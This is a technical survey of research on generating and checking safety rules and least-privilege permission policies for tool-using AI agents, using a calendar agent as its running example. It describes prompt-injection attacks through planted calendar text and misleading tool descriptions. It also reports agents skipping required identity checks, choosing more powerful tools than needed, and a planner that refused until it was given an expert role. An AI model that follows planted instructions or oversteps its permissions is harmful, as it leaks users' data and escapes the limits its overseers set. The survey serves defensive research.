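A program that performs hazard analysis can itself cause harm, for example by inventing a safety standard or leaving out a danger. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) therefore built an STPA tool and applied STPA to it. They found, among other hazards, that a tampered system description could steer the analysis, and their tool treats the description as untrusted input. A malicious server could steer a generator in the same way through a misleading tool description.

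Their tool also uses ordinary software to create a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of failure. The language model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why none applies, so it cannot silently skip one. The model still proposes the control structure, which determines how many slots there are. On the same three systems, the average number of unsafe actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4.

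After the model finishes, fixed checks look for problems such as untestable language. They reject constraints that use words like "adequate" or "timely". Doshi and colleagues' second requirement uses a similar word, "promptly". Engineers can always read the draft, but the software will not produce a PDF for distribution until someone has fixed the errors or recorded a reason for overriding them.

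Tetteh and colleagues used the analysis of their own tool to derive eight principles for governing it, such as logging every model call and recording the exact model version. They also wrote 21 principles for the content of an analysis. They tested whether models would arrive at the same principles when analyzing the tool. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight governance principles and 18 of the 21 others. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together covered three governance principles and 12 of the others.

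This is weaker evidence of independent discovery than it looks, because the models' instructions already contained all 29 principles. The scoring also relied on keyword patterns, and no safety experts assessed the results. But the weaker pair covered six of the eight governance principles in a run without any of these instructions, so models can find at least some of them unaided.

In a separate experiment, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, including fabricated citations and omitted types of failure. Adding the 21 content principles to the instructions raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. Tetteh and colleagues wrote the scoring rules themselves, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a generator needs specific instructions about what a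 good constraint contains.

### Having the agent look for its own dangers

Chen and Cong (2025), in *AGENTGUARD*, start with the agent's planner, the language model that selects which tools to call, rather than with stakeholders. The planner already has information about the tools, and it can propose and run plans the agent might actually make. Chen and Cong prompt it to find workflows that violate basic security principles, especially combinations of calls that look harmless individually.

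For each dangerous workflow, the planner writes a test and a way to detect the bad outcome, then runs the test in a controlled environment. If the bad outcome occurs, a model writes a constraint to prevent it. AgentGuard applies the constraint and runs the test again to check whether it works. When a test produces the bad outcome, it proves that the agent's tools can cause it, which a written hazard analysis does not.

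Chen and Cong tried the system on one coding agent, Aider, running on GPT-4o. The planner refused to look for unsafe workflows until they gave it an additional role as an expert. It then proposed workflows that used capabilities it did not have, such as an SSH client for logging in to other computers. Telling it not to invent things made no noticeable difference, but asking it to list its tools and think about each one before looking for dangers worked better.

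The constraints were less successful. They were rules for SELinux, a Linux feature that restricts which files and resources a program can use. Many referred to file categories that did not exist on the machine, such as `sensitive_t`, and the model could not reliably create them, even with error messages and explicit instructions. Very few of the many generated rules could take effect. Chen and Cong built AgentGuard during a hackathon and report no success rates, so their work shows that the process can succeed but not how often.

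The approach would probably find some of the calendar agent's dangers, such as sending the whole calendar to a stranger. It is less likely to find a failure to tell an attendee about a change, because this violates no security principle. The planner may also miss the same dangers as the agent. A model that doesn't treat an appointment title as private when writing an email may also fail to flag it when asked to look for leaks.

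### Extracting only what is written

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, avoid inventing prohibitions by taking them only from existing text. Their program, AgentPex, checks the records of an agent's completed runs. A language model first extracts rules from the agent's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tool schemas. The extraction prompts restrict the model to explicit constraints and forbid it from adding best practices.

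One type of rule, a forbidden edge, names two tools that the agent must not call in a given order and gives the reason. The model looks for statements such as "Never call X after Y" and returns an empty list if it finds none. Ordinary software then compares each pair of consecutive calls with the list. This check is simple and repeatable, but a harmless call between the two listed tools would hide the violation.

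Extraction seems fairly accurate when there are rules to extract. Sharma and colleagues checked ten extracted rules for a telecom customer-service agent. Nine matched the system prompt fully, and the tenth was missing a condition. They also checked ten passages of the prompt and found that the extracted rules included all but one, which was about formatting. These samples are small, and nine out of ten is consistent with a true rate as low as about 55%. A missing condition can also matter a great deal. For example, shortening "no refunds without a manager's approval" to "no refunds" would prohibit refunds that a manager had approved.

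The instruction to be explicit does not entirely prevent interpretation either. In one example from Sharma and colleagues, a rule forbids canceling a flight reservation directly after sending a customer a certificate. The stated reason is that a refund must follow verification, but that requirement does not clearly forbid canceling right after sending a certificate.

The extracted rules revealed violations that a test of the final result had missed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 (83%) of the 58 runs in which it got a perfect score for the outcome. Most violations in the Claude runs (449 of 723) were less serious than that rate suggests. In these, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the prompt prohibited. OpenAI's o4-mini skipped a required identity check in seven cases, which is more worrying. Extraction gives a generator both kinds of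 rule but doesn't identify which ones protect people from harm.

### Inference or extraction

Extracting forbidden sequences from the calendar agent's declarations would return an empty list, because a declaration like "Sends an email to an address" contains no prohibition. Extraction would find Doshi and colleagues' two requirements if a developer had written them in the system prompt, but then someone would already have done the hazard analysis.

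Missing rules appear to be common. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety and found that 61% stated no requirements for the agent's behavior and 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. All the benchmarks with verifiable rules concerned agents with a narrow purpose, such as airline customer service. A company with written staff policies will have more rules to extract than these figures suggest, but the typical personal assistant with a few MCP servers will not.

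A generator therefore has to infer most of the rules that matter here, and its mistakes need to be caught. A program can catch some of them by comparing the rules with the tool list. For example, it can discard a rule about an SSH client if the agent doesn't have one. But the declarations can't be used to check an assumption that attendees want an email after every change, because that is a claim about people, who might prefer one message at the end of the day.

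Inference can produce unwarranted rules that cause over-blocking, while extraction can miss rules and cause under-blocking, which is harder to notice. Inference is therefore better suited to drafting rules that someone will review. Extraction is better suited to rules that the software will enforce immediately, since a rule that quotes the developer's own instruction is much less likely to block something the developer wanted.

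A generator can use both methods if it records where each rule came from. It can store an extracted rule with the sentence that states it, and an inferred rule with the hazard and loss it was inferred from. STPA already produces the links to hazards and losses. A reviewer who decides that a supposed loss does not matter can then remove every rule that depends on it without judging each one.

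## Forbidding everything a task does not need

Hazard analysis can only rule out dangers that a person or model has thought of. The alternative is to work out what authority a task needs and forbid everything else, so nobody has to imagine the harm first.

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended basing access on "permission rather than exclusion", with no access as the default, as *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) recounts. Companies rarely set permissions for individual tasks. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), they settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could give an employee new permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can compute new permissions for each one.

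### The authority needed to move one meeting

Suppose the user asks the calendar agent to move tomorrow's noon meeting with Bob to three o'clock and tell everyone who is attending. This takes all three tools, so the limits have to apply to how the agent uses each one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes finer levels at which least privilege can apply, including the inputs of each call and the amount of data a tool returns to the model. At those levels, the request leaves a lot to forbid:

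| Tool | What the request needs | What the agent may not do |
|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | Tomorrow's events | Read the rest of the calendar |
| `update_event` | That meeting's `event_id`, with a new `start` and `end` | Change another event, the title or the guest list |
| `send_email` | One message to each attendee about the new time | Write to anyone else, or keep writing |

A rule about inputs cannot enforce the first row, because `list_events` has no inputs and returns everything. Other software would have to filter the tool's output. The other two rows depend on which event is the meeting with Bob and who is attending, and the request does not include those facts. The agent has to read the calendar to find them, and the calendar may contain text from strangers. A generator must therefore either write its rules before it has the facts or revise them using data that an attacker could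 have written.

### Progent's generated rules

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives the tool definitions and the user's request. It removes tools that are irrelevant to the request and restricts the inputs of the others. The model has read no outside data at this stage, so planted text cannot influence the first policy.

Once the agent has read the calendar, the policy might look like this, in a simplified version of Progent's notation with invented values:

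```
allow list_events
allow update_event when event_id == "evt_203"
                    and start == "15:00" and end == "16:00"
allow send_email   when address in ["bob@example.com",
                                    "dana@example.com"]
```

Ordinary software checks each call against the policy. Forbid rules take precedence over allow rules, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it tells the agent why, so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

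A rule does not restrict inputs it leaves out. The second rule above would let the agent rename the meeting or replace its guest list, and the third would let it write anything to Bob. A good generator has to account for every input in the schema, including the optional ones.

Updating the policy takes up to three steps. After a tool call, a model first decides whether the result could matter for the policy, without seeing the result. If it could, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

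A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If a new policy allows anything the old one blocked, the change is an expansion and needs approval from a person or a preset rule. An attacker who fools the model still cannot add a permission without triggering this check.

The protection depends on how narrow the first policy is. Suppose the first policy for the calendar request allows email to any address, because the generator does not have the attendees' addresses yet. A planted instruction in an event could then cause the model to propose a list containing Bob, Dana and the attacker. The solver would accept that list without the user's approval, because it is narrower than "any address". If the first policy allowed no email, that list would count as an expansion and need the user's approval, but so would a correct list.

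An agent can also keep permissions it no longer needs. Progent normally doesn't update its permissions after an action such as sending an email, so the agent could keep writing to Bob after telling him the new time. *Lingering Authority* (2026) addresses this problem in coding agents with Portico, a system that grants access to a file for one step of a task and revokes it when that step ends.

### Progent's results

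In the latest version of their paper, Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent. Both benchmarks plant malicious instructions in data that the agent reads. GPT-4o served as the agent and also wrote the policies. To imitate a careless user, the system approved every expansion automatically. Without Progent, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks and 70.3% of the ASB attacks succeeded. With it, those rates fell to 1.0% and 3.9%, and the agent still completed about as many tasks.

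Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5% without any updates. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person checking every expansion would have few to review. With human review, the rate fell to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would reject any expansion that added a malicious address, and real reviewers may not recognize one.

The attacks that still worked on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed relevant to the task. A generator that works from declarations has little information beyond those names and descriptions. Rules written by hand, with knowledge of which tools to trust, stopped all of these attacks.

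Progent's absolute benefit is smaller for newer models. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. Neither benchmark measures overreach, although the same rules should prevent some of it. For example, an agent asked to suggest which emails to delete does not need a tool that deletes them, so the rules should forbid that tool.

### Choosing among a service's own permissions

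Progent relies on a language model to judge what a task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) replaces that judgment with a calculation based on OAuth scopes, the bundles of permissions that a service offers to outside apps. Each scope covers a known set of methods, the individual operations the service can perform. MiniScope arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, placing a scope below any other that covers all its methods and more.

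The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in it. Each scope v has a variable x that is 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 otherwise:

minimize Σ cost(v) · x(v), with at least one selected scope covering each call

A scope's score is the number of methods it allows, and lower is better. A simple lookup would not always find the best answer, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods fall under more than one branch of the hierarchy. If the agent does not already have the scopes it needs, the user can refuse them or allow them once, for the session, or permanently.

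Zhu and colleagues also gave five models the plans and the table of scopes and asked them for the least permissions. The three commercial models, including GPT-5, matched the solver in 70–83% of cases, and the two open models matched it in 20–34%. These figures measure accuracy only if the solver's cost function is the right way to compare scopes. Zhu and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector requested access to 12 methods when its advertised actions needed only five. The extra permissions would have let it change and delete events, although its interface described it as read-only.

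MiniScope cannot restrict calls within a scope. A scope that allows the agent to edit the meeting with Bob also allows it to edit other events. The calculation also starts from the agent's plan, so if planted text adds a deletion to the plan, the solver will find the smallest scope that permits deletion. The user then has to notice that the task did not call for the deletion. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm permissions for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was.

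### Authorizing exact calls

Scopes authorize a type of action, such as making a transfer. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that splitting scopes more finely would not help, because the right inputs often depend on results that are not yet available. Their system, PAuth, authorizes only the calls, with specific inputs, that the user's request implies.

In their example, the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is above $1,000. Chase's server receives the signed request and uses its own language model to translate it into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the part of the program that determines the transfer, including the formula for the amount and the condition on the balance. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure, so Chase can check that a $300 payment is a quarter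 of a balance that came from Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 unauthorized calls, such as payments with a changed recipient. PAuth stopped all 634 calls by asking the user about them. As originally worded, 71 of the tasks ran without questions to the user. The other 29 were vague or referred the agent to a file or message for details. After the researchers rewrote those 29 to state the details, all 100 tasks ran without questions.

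The calendar request would probably trigger questions too. PAuth's short programs have no loops, so the model has to write out one email per attendee before the number of attendees is available. PAuth also treats text composed by a language model as unpredictable, so no actual email text would match the rule. The agent could avoid the questions by first rewriting the request with the addresses and exact message filled in, but the user would have to check and approve the new version.

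According to Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, translation errors will almost always cause needless questions, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match a malicious call by chance. This argument is convincing for an attacker's account number but less so for a misunderstanding. If the user has two noon meetings with Bob, the server's model and the agent may both pick the wrong one, and the call will then match the rule.

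The three systems differ mainly in what they treat as the unit of authority:

| System | Starts from | Grants | Asks for approval when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | The request and tool definitions | Calls whose inputs meet certain conditions | An update would allow something new |
| MiniScope | The agent's plan and the service's scopes | Whole scopes | The plan needs another scope |
| PAuth | The request and tool definitions | Specific calls, with values or formulas for their inputs | A call does not match the request |

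A generator could also estimate what a task needs from records of past use, but these three start from the task at hand.

### Too much and too little authority at once

A model has a good chance of working out what a task needs when the agent has three tools with short schemas. A coding agent that works in a terminal is harder to restrict, because even a simple command to run a test may do things not mentioned in the request, such as reading configuration files, starting other programs and writing temporary files.

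Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, measured this with 120 realistic terminal tasks. Their benchmark, AuthBench, is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name that Sharma, Jiang and colleagues built for PAuth. A model reads the instruction and the terminal environment, then writes a policy listing the files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Programs check whether the agent can finish the task under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

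Leading models often left out permissions that the task required while granting others that were unnecessary or sensitive. Telling a model to be stricter or more generous would therefore fix one kind of error but might worsen the other. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of failure. Some granted too much, and others granted so little that tasks failed.

Yan and colleagues attribute the problem to making the model find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one in a single step. They split the work into two stages. The model first simulates the task from start to finish and lists every permission it might need, then checks whether each one is necessary and whether it is sensitive. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for the models that had been too strict, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested. For the calendar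 request, the model would add `send_email` in the first stage, then check in the second whether the agent needs to write to anyone besides the attendees.

Agents that select their own tools also sometimes choose more powerful ones than the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 models chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases. A generated policy that allows only the weaker tool would prevent this, provided the generator judges the task better than the agent does.

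### When there is no smallest grant

All of this assumes that each task has a single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, shows that it may not. Xu defines a task T as a set of operations and a grant F as a set of scopes. The footprint of a grant, A(F), is every operation that its scopes allow. A grant is sufficient if its footprint includes the whole task:

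T ⊆ A(F)

Grant F is no larger than grant G if A(F) ⊆ A(G). A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant's footprint is a strict subset of its own.

Suppose a task only needs to list events. One scope allows listing and editing events, while another allows listing events and reading contacts. If the service offers no scope for listing alone, both are minimal. Neither footprint contains the other, so the subset order cannot rank them.

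Xu's main example is an agent that needs to read metadata about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Two scopes are minimal:

| Scope | Methods allowed | Services reached | Methods that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

A company worried about leaks might prefer the first scope because it reaches fewer services, while one worried about damage might prefer the second because it allows fewer changes. Xu infers whether a method changes anything from the type of web request, so some of the 61 methods counted as making changes under the "read-only" scope may not change anything. MiniScope's cost function counts only methods, so MiniScope would choose `bigquery` even though that scope includes more methods that can change something.

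To find out how common this is, Xu analyzed the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. In Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, 29.8–33.3% of tasks had no single smallest grant, depending on the type of access. For Google, the figure was 3.2%, which Xu links to its more finely divided scopes. Xu built the tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, so agents in actual use may encounter this more or less often.

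The choice of minimal grant can greatly affect how many operations are allowed. For editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, one minimal grant allows six operations and another allows 265. Microsoft assigns each permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but the levels often don't distinguish between competing grants. In one case, two minimal grants have the same level, but one gives access to 355 endpoints (addresses for individual operations) and the other to 11.

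Xu then asked six leading models, each from a different company, to pick the grant that gave the least additional authority from a mix of minimal and unnecessarily large ones. In 1,708 decisions, they picked a minimal grant 99.0% of the time. Xu also compared the grants on four risk measures: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services reached, and whether the grant includes administrative functions. Only 66.7% of the models' choices were the smallest on all four. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on every measure and better on at least one.

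A grant can be minimal and still be a poor choice in this way, because minimality depends on which operations it allows and the risk measures depend on how many. The 22.1% figure is the more worrying one, since a grant that is smallest on all four measures does not always exist. In a separate test with only minimal grants, the models picked the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw only the permission names, and 79.9% of the time when they also saw how many operations each grant allowed. A generator can easily add those counts to its prompt, and Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

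Progent and PAuth can avoid some of these ties because they check individual calls rather than choosing among a vendor's bundles. But a task that can be done in more than one way can also have more than one smallest grant. With Google's calendar tool, the agent can notify attendees by turning on notifications in `update_event`, without needing permission to send email. With a calendar tool without that option, it needs `send_email`, which lets it send them any text. A generator that compares the two plans can remove a risk that restrictions on `send_email` would not fully remove.

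### Harmful uses of necessary authority

Starting from the task has a clear advantage over hazard analysis when nobody has supplied the stakeholders and their values, because the request limits what the agent may do. Forbidding everything else by default also covers dangers that nobody predicted. However, if the generator overlooks something the task needs, the rules will block it. Each set of rules also applies to only one request, so a person approving a deployment cannot read the rules in advance and has to judge the generator instead.

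No policy of this kind can forbid a harmful action that uses only the authority the task needs. In Doshi and colleagues' example, the agent moves a meeting with Bob and reveals a medical appointment in its email to him. Progent's rule would allow this email because the task required emailing Bob about the meeting. PAuth would show the user a prompt about the email's text, but the user would have to notice the private detail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the least privilege for the task, such as persuading an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. They excluded two such attacks, which steered the agent to a different hotel, from their AgentDojo test, so the 1.0% result does not cover them.

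An allowed call can also be wrong because circumstances have changed. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) notes that a call may still be permitted when the evidence that justified it is out of date. For example, Bob might cancel the meeting after the agent has read the calendar, and the agent would still be allowed to move it.

Prohibitions based on hazards are therefore still necessary, but they can focus on misuse of the tools that tasks require. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes combining task-based permissions with an upper limit for each role and separate bans on dangerous combinations of permissions. Progent similarly has fixed rules, written by people, that it checks before the generated policy. A fixed prohibition holds for every task, whatever the generator writes. But a fixed permission also overrides the generated policy, so if a company always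 allows email to its own staff, the agent can send it even when the user has only asked for tomorrow's schedule.

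## Turning written rules into executable policy

A fixed prohibition usually starts as an English sentence that a person or program has to translate into a policy, and the translation can introduce errors.

### Losing one condition

Suppose someone has written this rule for the calendar agent: "The agent must not change an event unless the user organized it and it has not started yet." In a simple notation, where the software blocks any call that no rule allows, the rule becomes:

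```
allow update_event when event.organizer == user
                    and event.status == "upcoming"
```

Now suppose the generator drops the first condition:

```
allow update_event when event.status == "upcoming"
```

Dana organized tomorrow's budget review (`evt_310`), and the user is only a guest. The first version blocks the call `update_event(event_id="evt_310", start="15:00", end="16:00")`, but the second allows it. If the calendar service lets guests make changes, the agent can move Dana's meeting for everyone.

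The second version looks correct because it is valid, names a real tool, and still protects past events. Dropping a condition from a deny rule has the opposite effect and causes over-blocking.

Writing the same sentence as a deny rule creates a different trap:

```
deny update_event when event.organizer != user
                    or event.status != "upcoming"
```

The English sentence uses "and", but the deny rule needs "or". With "and", the rule would block a change only if someone else organized the event *and* it had already started, so Dana's meeting would again be unprotected.

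### How often models mistranslate rules

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested a Claude model on translating 372 English access rules into Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy checker. They compared a single prompt with a longer process that uses the same model. The longer process first splits each rule into its decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose, then generates the code, checks it with a validator and tests, and returns any errors to the model.

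They describe four mistakes that a compiler does not catch. Each has an equivalent for the calendar agent:

| Mistake | Calendar example |
|---|---|
| No active deny rule | "Never email outsiders" becomes a default of "no", which any rule that allows `send_email` will override |
| A missing condition | The agent may change any upcoming event, including Dana's |
| A subject that is too broad | "Bob's assistant may move board meetings" becomes "assistants may move board meetings" |
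| No default answer | The software gets no decision about an unlisted call and may let it through |

With the single prompt, the model wrote faulty code for 62.5% of the rules that denied something. It left out the ownership condition, such as "their own records", in 60% of the rules that needed one, and the status condition, such as "pending", in 44% of the rules that needed one. The longer process reduced both kinds of omission to zero. In that process, ordinary software searches the English sentence for such phrases and sends the model a specific error message if the Rego has no matching condition.

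These percentages come from only eight rules that denied something, five with ownership conditions and nine with status conditions. Three omissions out of five are consistent with a true omission rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If the longer process dropped a quarter of ownership conditions, it would still have about a 24% chance of a perfect score on five rules. The longer process also got one of the eight deny rules wrong, although Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy write that their checks eliminated these failures. A phrase search works only for the wording its author expected, so a search for "their own" would miss the calendar rule, which expresses ownership as "the user organized it".

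The longer process produced correct code for 50.3% of the 372 rules, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt. Most of that difference comes from rules for which the single prompt produced no code. It translated only 77 rules, while the longer process translated 206. On the 77 rules that both translated, the scores were much closer, at 90.9% for the longer process and 74.0% for the single prompt.

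"Correct" here means that the code passes the validator, a style check and two kinds of test. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that this is not the same as matching the author's intent. The tests come from the same extracted parts as the code, so a condition lost during extraction can be missing from both. The software also repairs tests. If a request that should be denied meets all the conditions in an allow rule, the software changes the request until it no longer does. For example, a test in which the agent moves Dana's upcoming meeting would expose the faulty calendar rule, but the repair step could change the meeting's status to "past". The rule would then block the request, and the test would pass.

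### Testing a policy with a different model

One way to reduce this problem is to have a different model write the tests. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 228 GitHub projects that use the policy languages Cedar, OpenFGA or Rego. One model reads a project's code, comments and documentation and writes an access policy, without seeing the developers' own. If the language's official validator rejects the policy, the model gets the error message and tries again. A model from another company reads the same material and writes test requests, each with an expected answer of "allow" or "deny".

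The ranges below cover two policy-writing models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and two test-writing models. Validity is measured per statement for Cedar and per policy for the other languages.

| Language | Valid before repair | Valid after repair | Agreement with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 89.3–97.3% | 100% | 98.2–99.6% |
| Cedar | 94.7–99.2% | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% |
| Rego | 89.0–93.0% | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% |

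Generating valid policies is nearly a solved problem, but valid Rego policies still failed to match the expected test results about a fifth of the time. Mostofa and colleagues link the differences between languages to the number of conditions behind each decision. In OpenFGA, 82% of test cases depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego cases depended on six or more. Prohibitions for an agent can easily involve that many, because a rule may depend on the user, the recipient, the time, the data and what the agent has already done.

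Some disagreements come from errors in the tests. When people reviewed 390 test cases, they found 91.5% to 96.9% correct, depending on the language. Agreement can also be too high, because both models read the same material and may misunderstand it in the same way. The process also rechecks tests that disagree with the policy, which tends to raise agreement. One model's tests exercised only 51% to 78% of a policy, depending on the language and the models.

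In a photo-sharing project, the developers' policy let one named user view a public album, while the generated policy let any signed-in user view it. The generated policy still passed every test from both test-writing models. Mostofa and colleagues treat the broader rule as a sensible generalization, and the album's name, `DoePublicPhotos`, supports that reading. But the same change to a private album would expose private photos, and a test writer who drew the same conclusion from the documentation would not catch it.

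The project also tested what helps a model fix an invalid policy. The model repaired 49 of 51 policies and statements when given the validator's error message, but none when given three similar valid policies and no error message. A generator should therefore return the exact error to the model, which is easy when software can detect the error.

### What software can check

Automatic checks on a policy can establish four things, each of which catches a different kind of mistake:

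| Check | Mistake it would catch in a calendar policy |
|---|---|
| Syntax | A missing bracket |
| Fit with the tool schema | A condition on `recipient`, when the input to `send_email` is called `address` |
| Logic of the rules | An allow rule that requires `start` to be both before 9:00 and after 17:00, so it never applies |
| Stated invariants | A policy that lets the agent change other people's events, when someone has stated that it never may |

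An invariant is a statement that must hold for every call the policy could allow. The faulty rule about Dana's meeting passes the first three checks, and the fourth can catch it only if someone has written the invariant.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AgentCore Policy, which automates the first three checks. AWS announced it in March in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The product runs in a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway blocks every call unless a policy permits it. It also hides from the model any tool that the policies would always deny.

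AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a system in which an administrator writes rules in English and a language model translates them into Cedar. Software converts the tools' MCP descriptions into a Cedar schema and rejects any policy that refers to a tool or input that doesn't exist. An analyzer then turns each policy into a logical formula and looks for policies that can never apply, or that allow or deny everything. The system sends both kinds of error back to the model for correction. The logical analysis is possible partly because Cedar has no loops.

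In one of Amazon's examples, a refund rule requires a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". The rule permits nothing because it says "and" where the author meant "or". In another, a discount rule applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order. The analyzer also compares rules with each other. If one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for them, the first has no effect, because a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule in Cedar.

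Like Progent's solver, the analyzer can also compare a new version of a policy with the old one. Adding a condition to an allow rule usually makes it stricter, but adding one to the rule's exception does the opposite. In Amazon's example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and an edit narrows the exclusion to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new version allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one blocked. The analyzer reports the new version as "more permissive", but a person still has to decide whether that was intended.

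By default, AgentCore does not create a policy if the analyzer finds any problem. An administrator can choose a setting that ignores all findings, which AWS describes as useful for testing.

### Errors that pass Amazon's checks

*Understanding Cedar policies*, in AWS's documentation, contains a small translation error. The English rule limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar code tests for `amount < 500`, so it blocks a refund of exactly $500. The code is valid, fits the schema, and neither allows nor blocks every request, so software would need another statement of the intended limit to find the mistake.

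Sometimes the policy language cannot express the rule. Standard Cedar policies use only the current request, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, so they cannot require one call to come before another. In August 2026, Amazon released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reported that Dogwood's rules can also depend on the agent's earlier actions. The calendar rule causes a different problem, because an `update_event` call contains the event's identifier but not its organizer. According to AWS, Cedar policies in AgentCore cannot use most information outside the call's inputs. Dogwood could probably express the rule if an earlier call had returned that one event's organizer, but the calendar server has no tool for looking up a single event.

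AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how the newer translator handles such cases. It splits a document into single rules, sets aside those that Dogwood cannot express, and translates the rest. It returns each policy next to its original sentence, along with a list of the rules it set aside. The list might include a ban on weekend wire transfers, because Dogwood cannot identify the day of the week. This is much safer than forcing every sentence into code, because the policy author knows which prohibitions the software won't enforce.

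Ambiguous sentences are harder to set aside because they can be translated, often in several ways. One of Amazon's example rules blocks a bank transfer if the total "transferred" in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The translator counts every attempted transfer, including blocked and failed ones, which Amazon calls the safer reading. But under this reading, a customer who is refused a $60,000 transfer cannot move even $10 for the next 12 hours.

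Another example rule prohibits the agent from starting a transfer unless it has verified the caller's identity for the same account within the previous 15 minutes. The translator turns this into a *permit* rule with verification as a condition, which works as long as no other rule permits transfers. If someone later adds a rule that lets customers move money between their own accounts, the agent can make those transfers without verifying anyone. This is the missing deny rule that Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe. A *forbid* rule with verification as its exception would still block unverified transfers, whatever permissions someone added.

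AWS warns that validation cannot confirm that a policy "says what its author meant" and leaves that judgment to the document's owner. The owner can compare each sentence with its code, but can find the problem with the transfer rule only by considering all the policies together.

### Compiling a policy document into code

ToolGuard, from IBM Research, turns a company's existing policy document into a separate check for each tool. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz et al., 2025) describes two stages. First, a model finds and quotes the passages that apply to each tool, then writes examples of calls that would follow or break each rule. For an airline, the rules about the 24-hour cancellation period, travel insurance and customer confirmation would all go with the tool `cancel_reservation`. Second, a model turns the examples into tests and writes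 Python code, retrying until the code passes or the model runs out of attempts.

The resulting guard runs just before each call. It can read the call's inputs and the conversation, and it can call read-only tools. A guard for `update_event` could call `list_events`, find Dana's name on the budget review and block the change. This makes ToolGuard more flexible than Cedar, but general-purpose code is much harder to analyze, so ToolGuard relies on tests rather than proofs.

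Finding the relevant passages was a weak point. On an airline policy with 14 tools, the best model overall, GPT-4o, found 77% of the passages that people had linked to the tools, and 88% of the passages it selected were correct. Its combined score for these two measures fell from 0.80 to 0.65 when Zwerdling and colleagues added unrelated retail policies to the end of the document. A missed passage produces no test and no code, so every later step can succeed despite the omission. ToolGuard offers an optional review screen that highlights the parts of the document no rule covers, so a reviewer can check them for omissions.

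The researchers wrote 61 tests by hand for the six tools that change something. Guards written by GPT-4.1 passed 82% of them on average when people had selected the passages and 75% when GPT-4o had. In many of the failures, errors in the generated code made the guards block acceptable calls.

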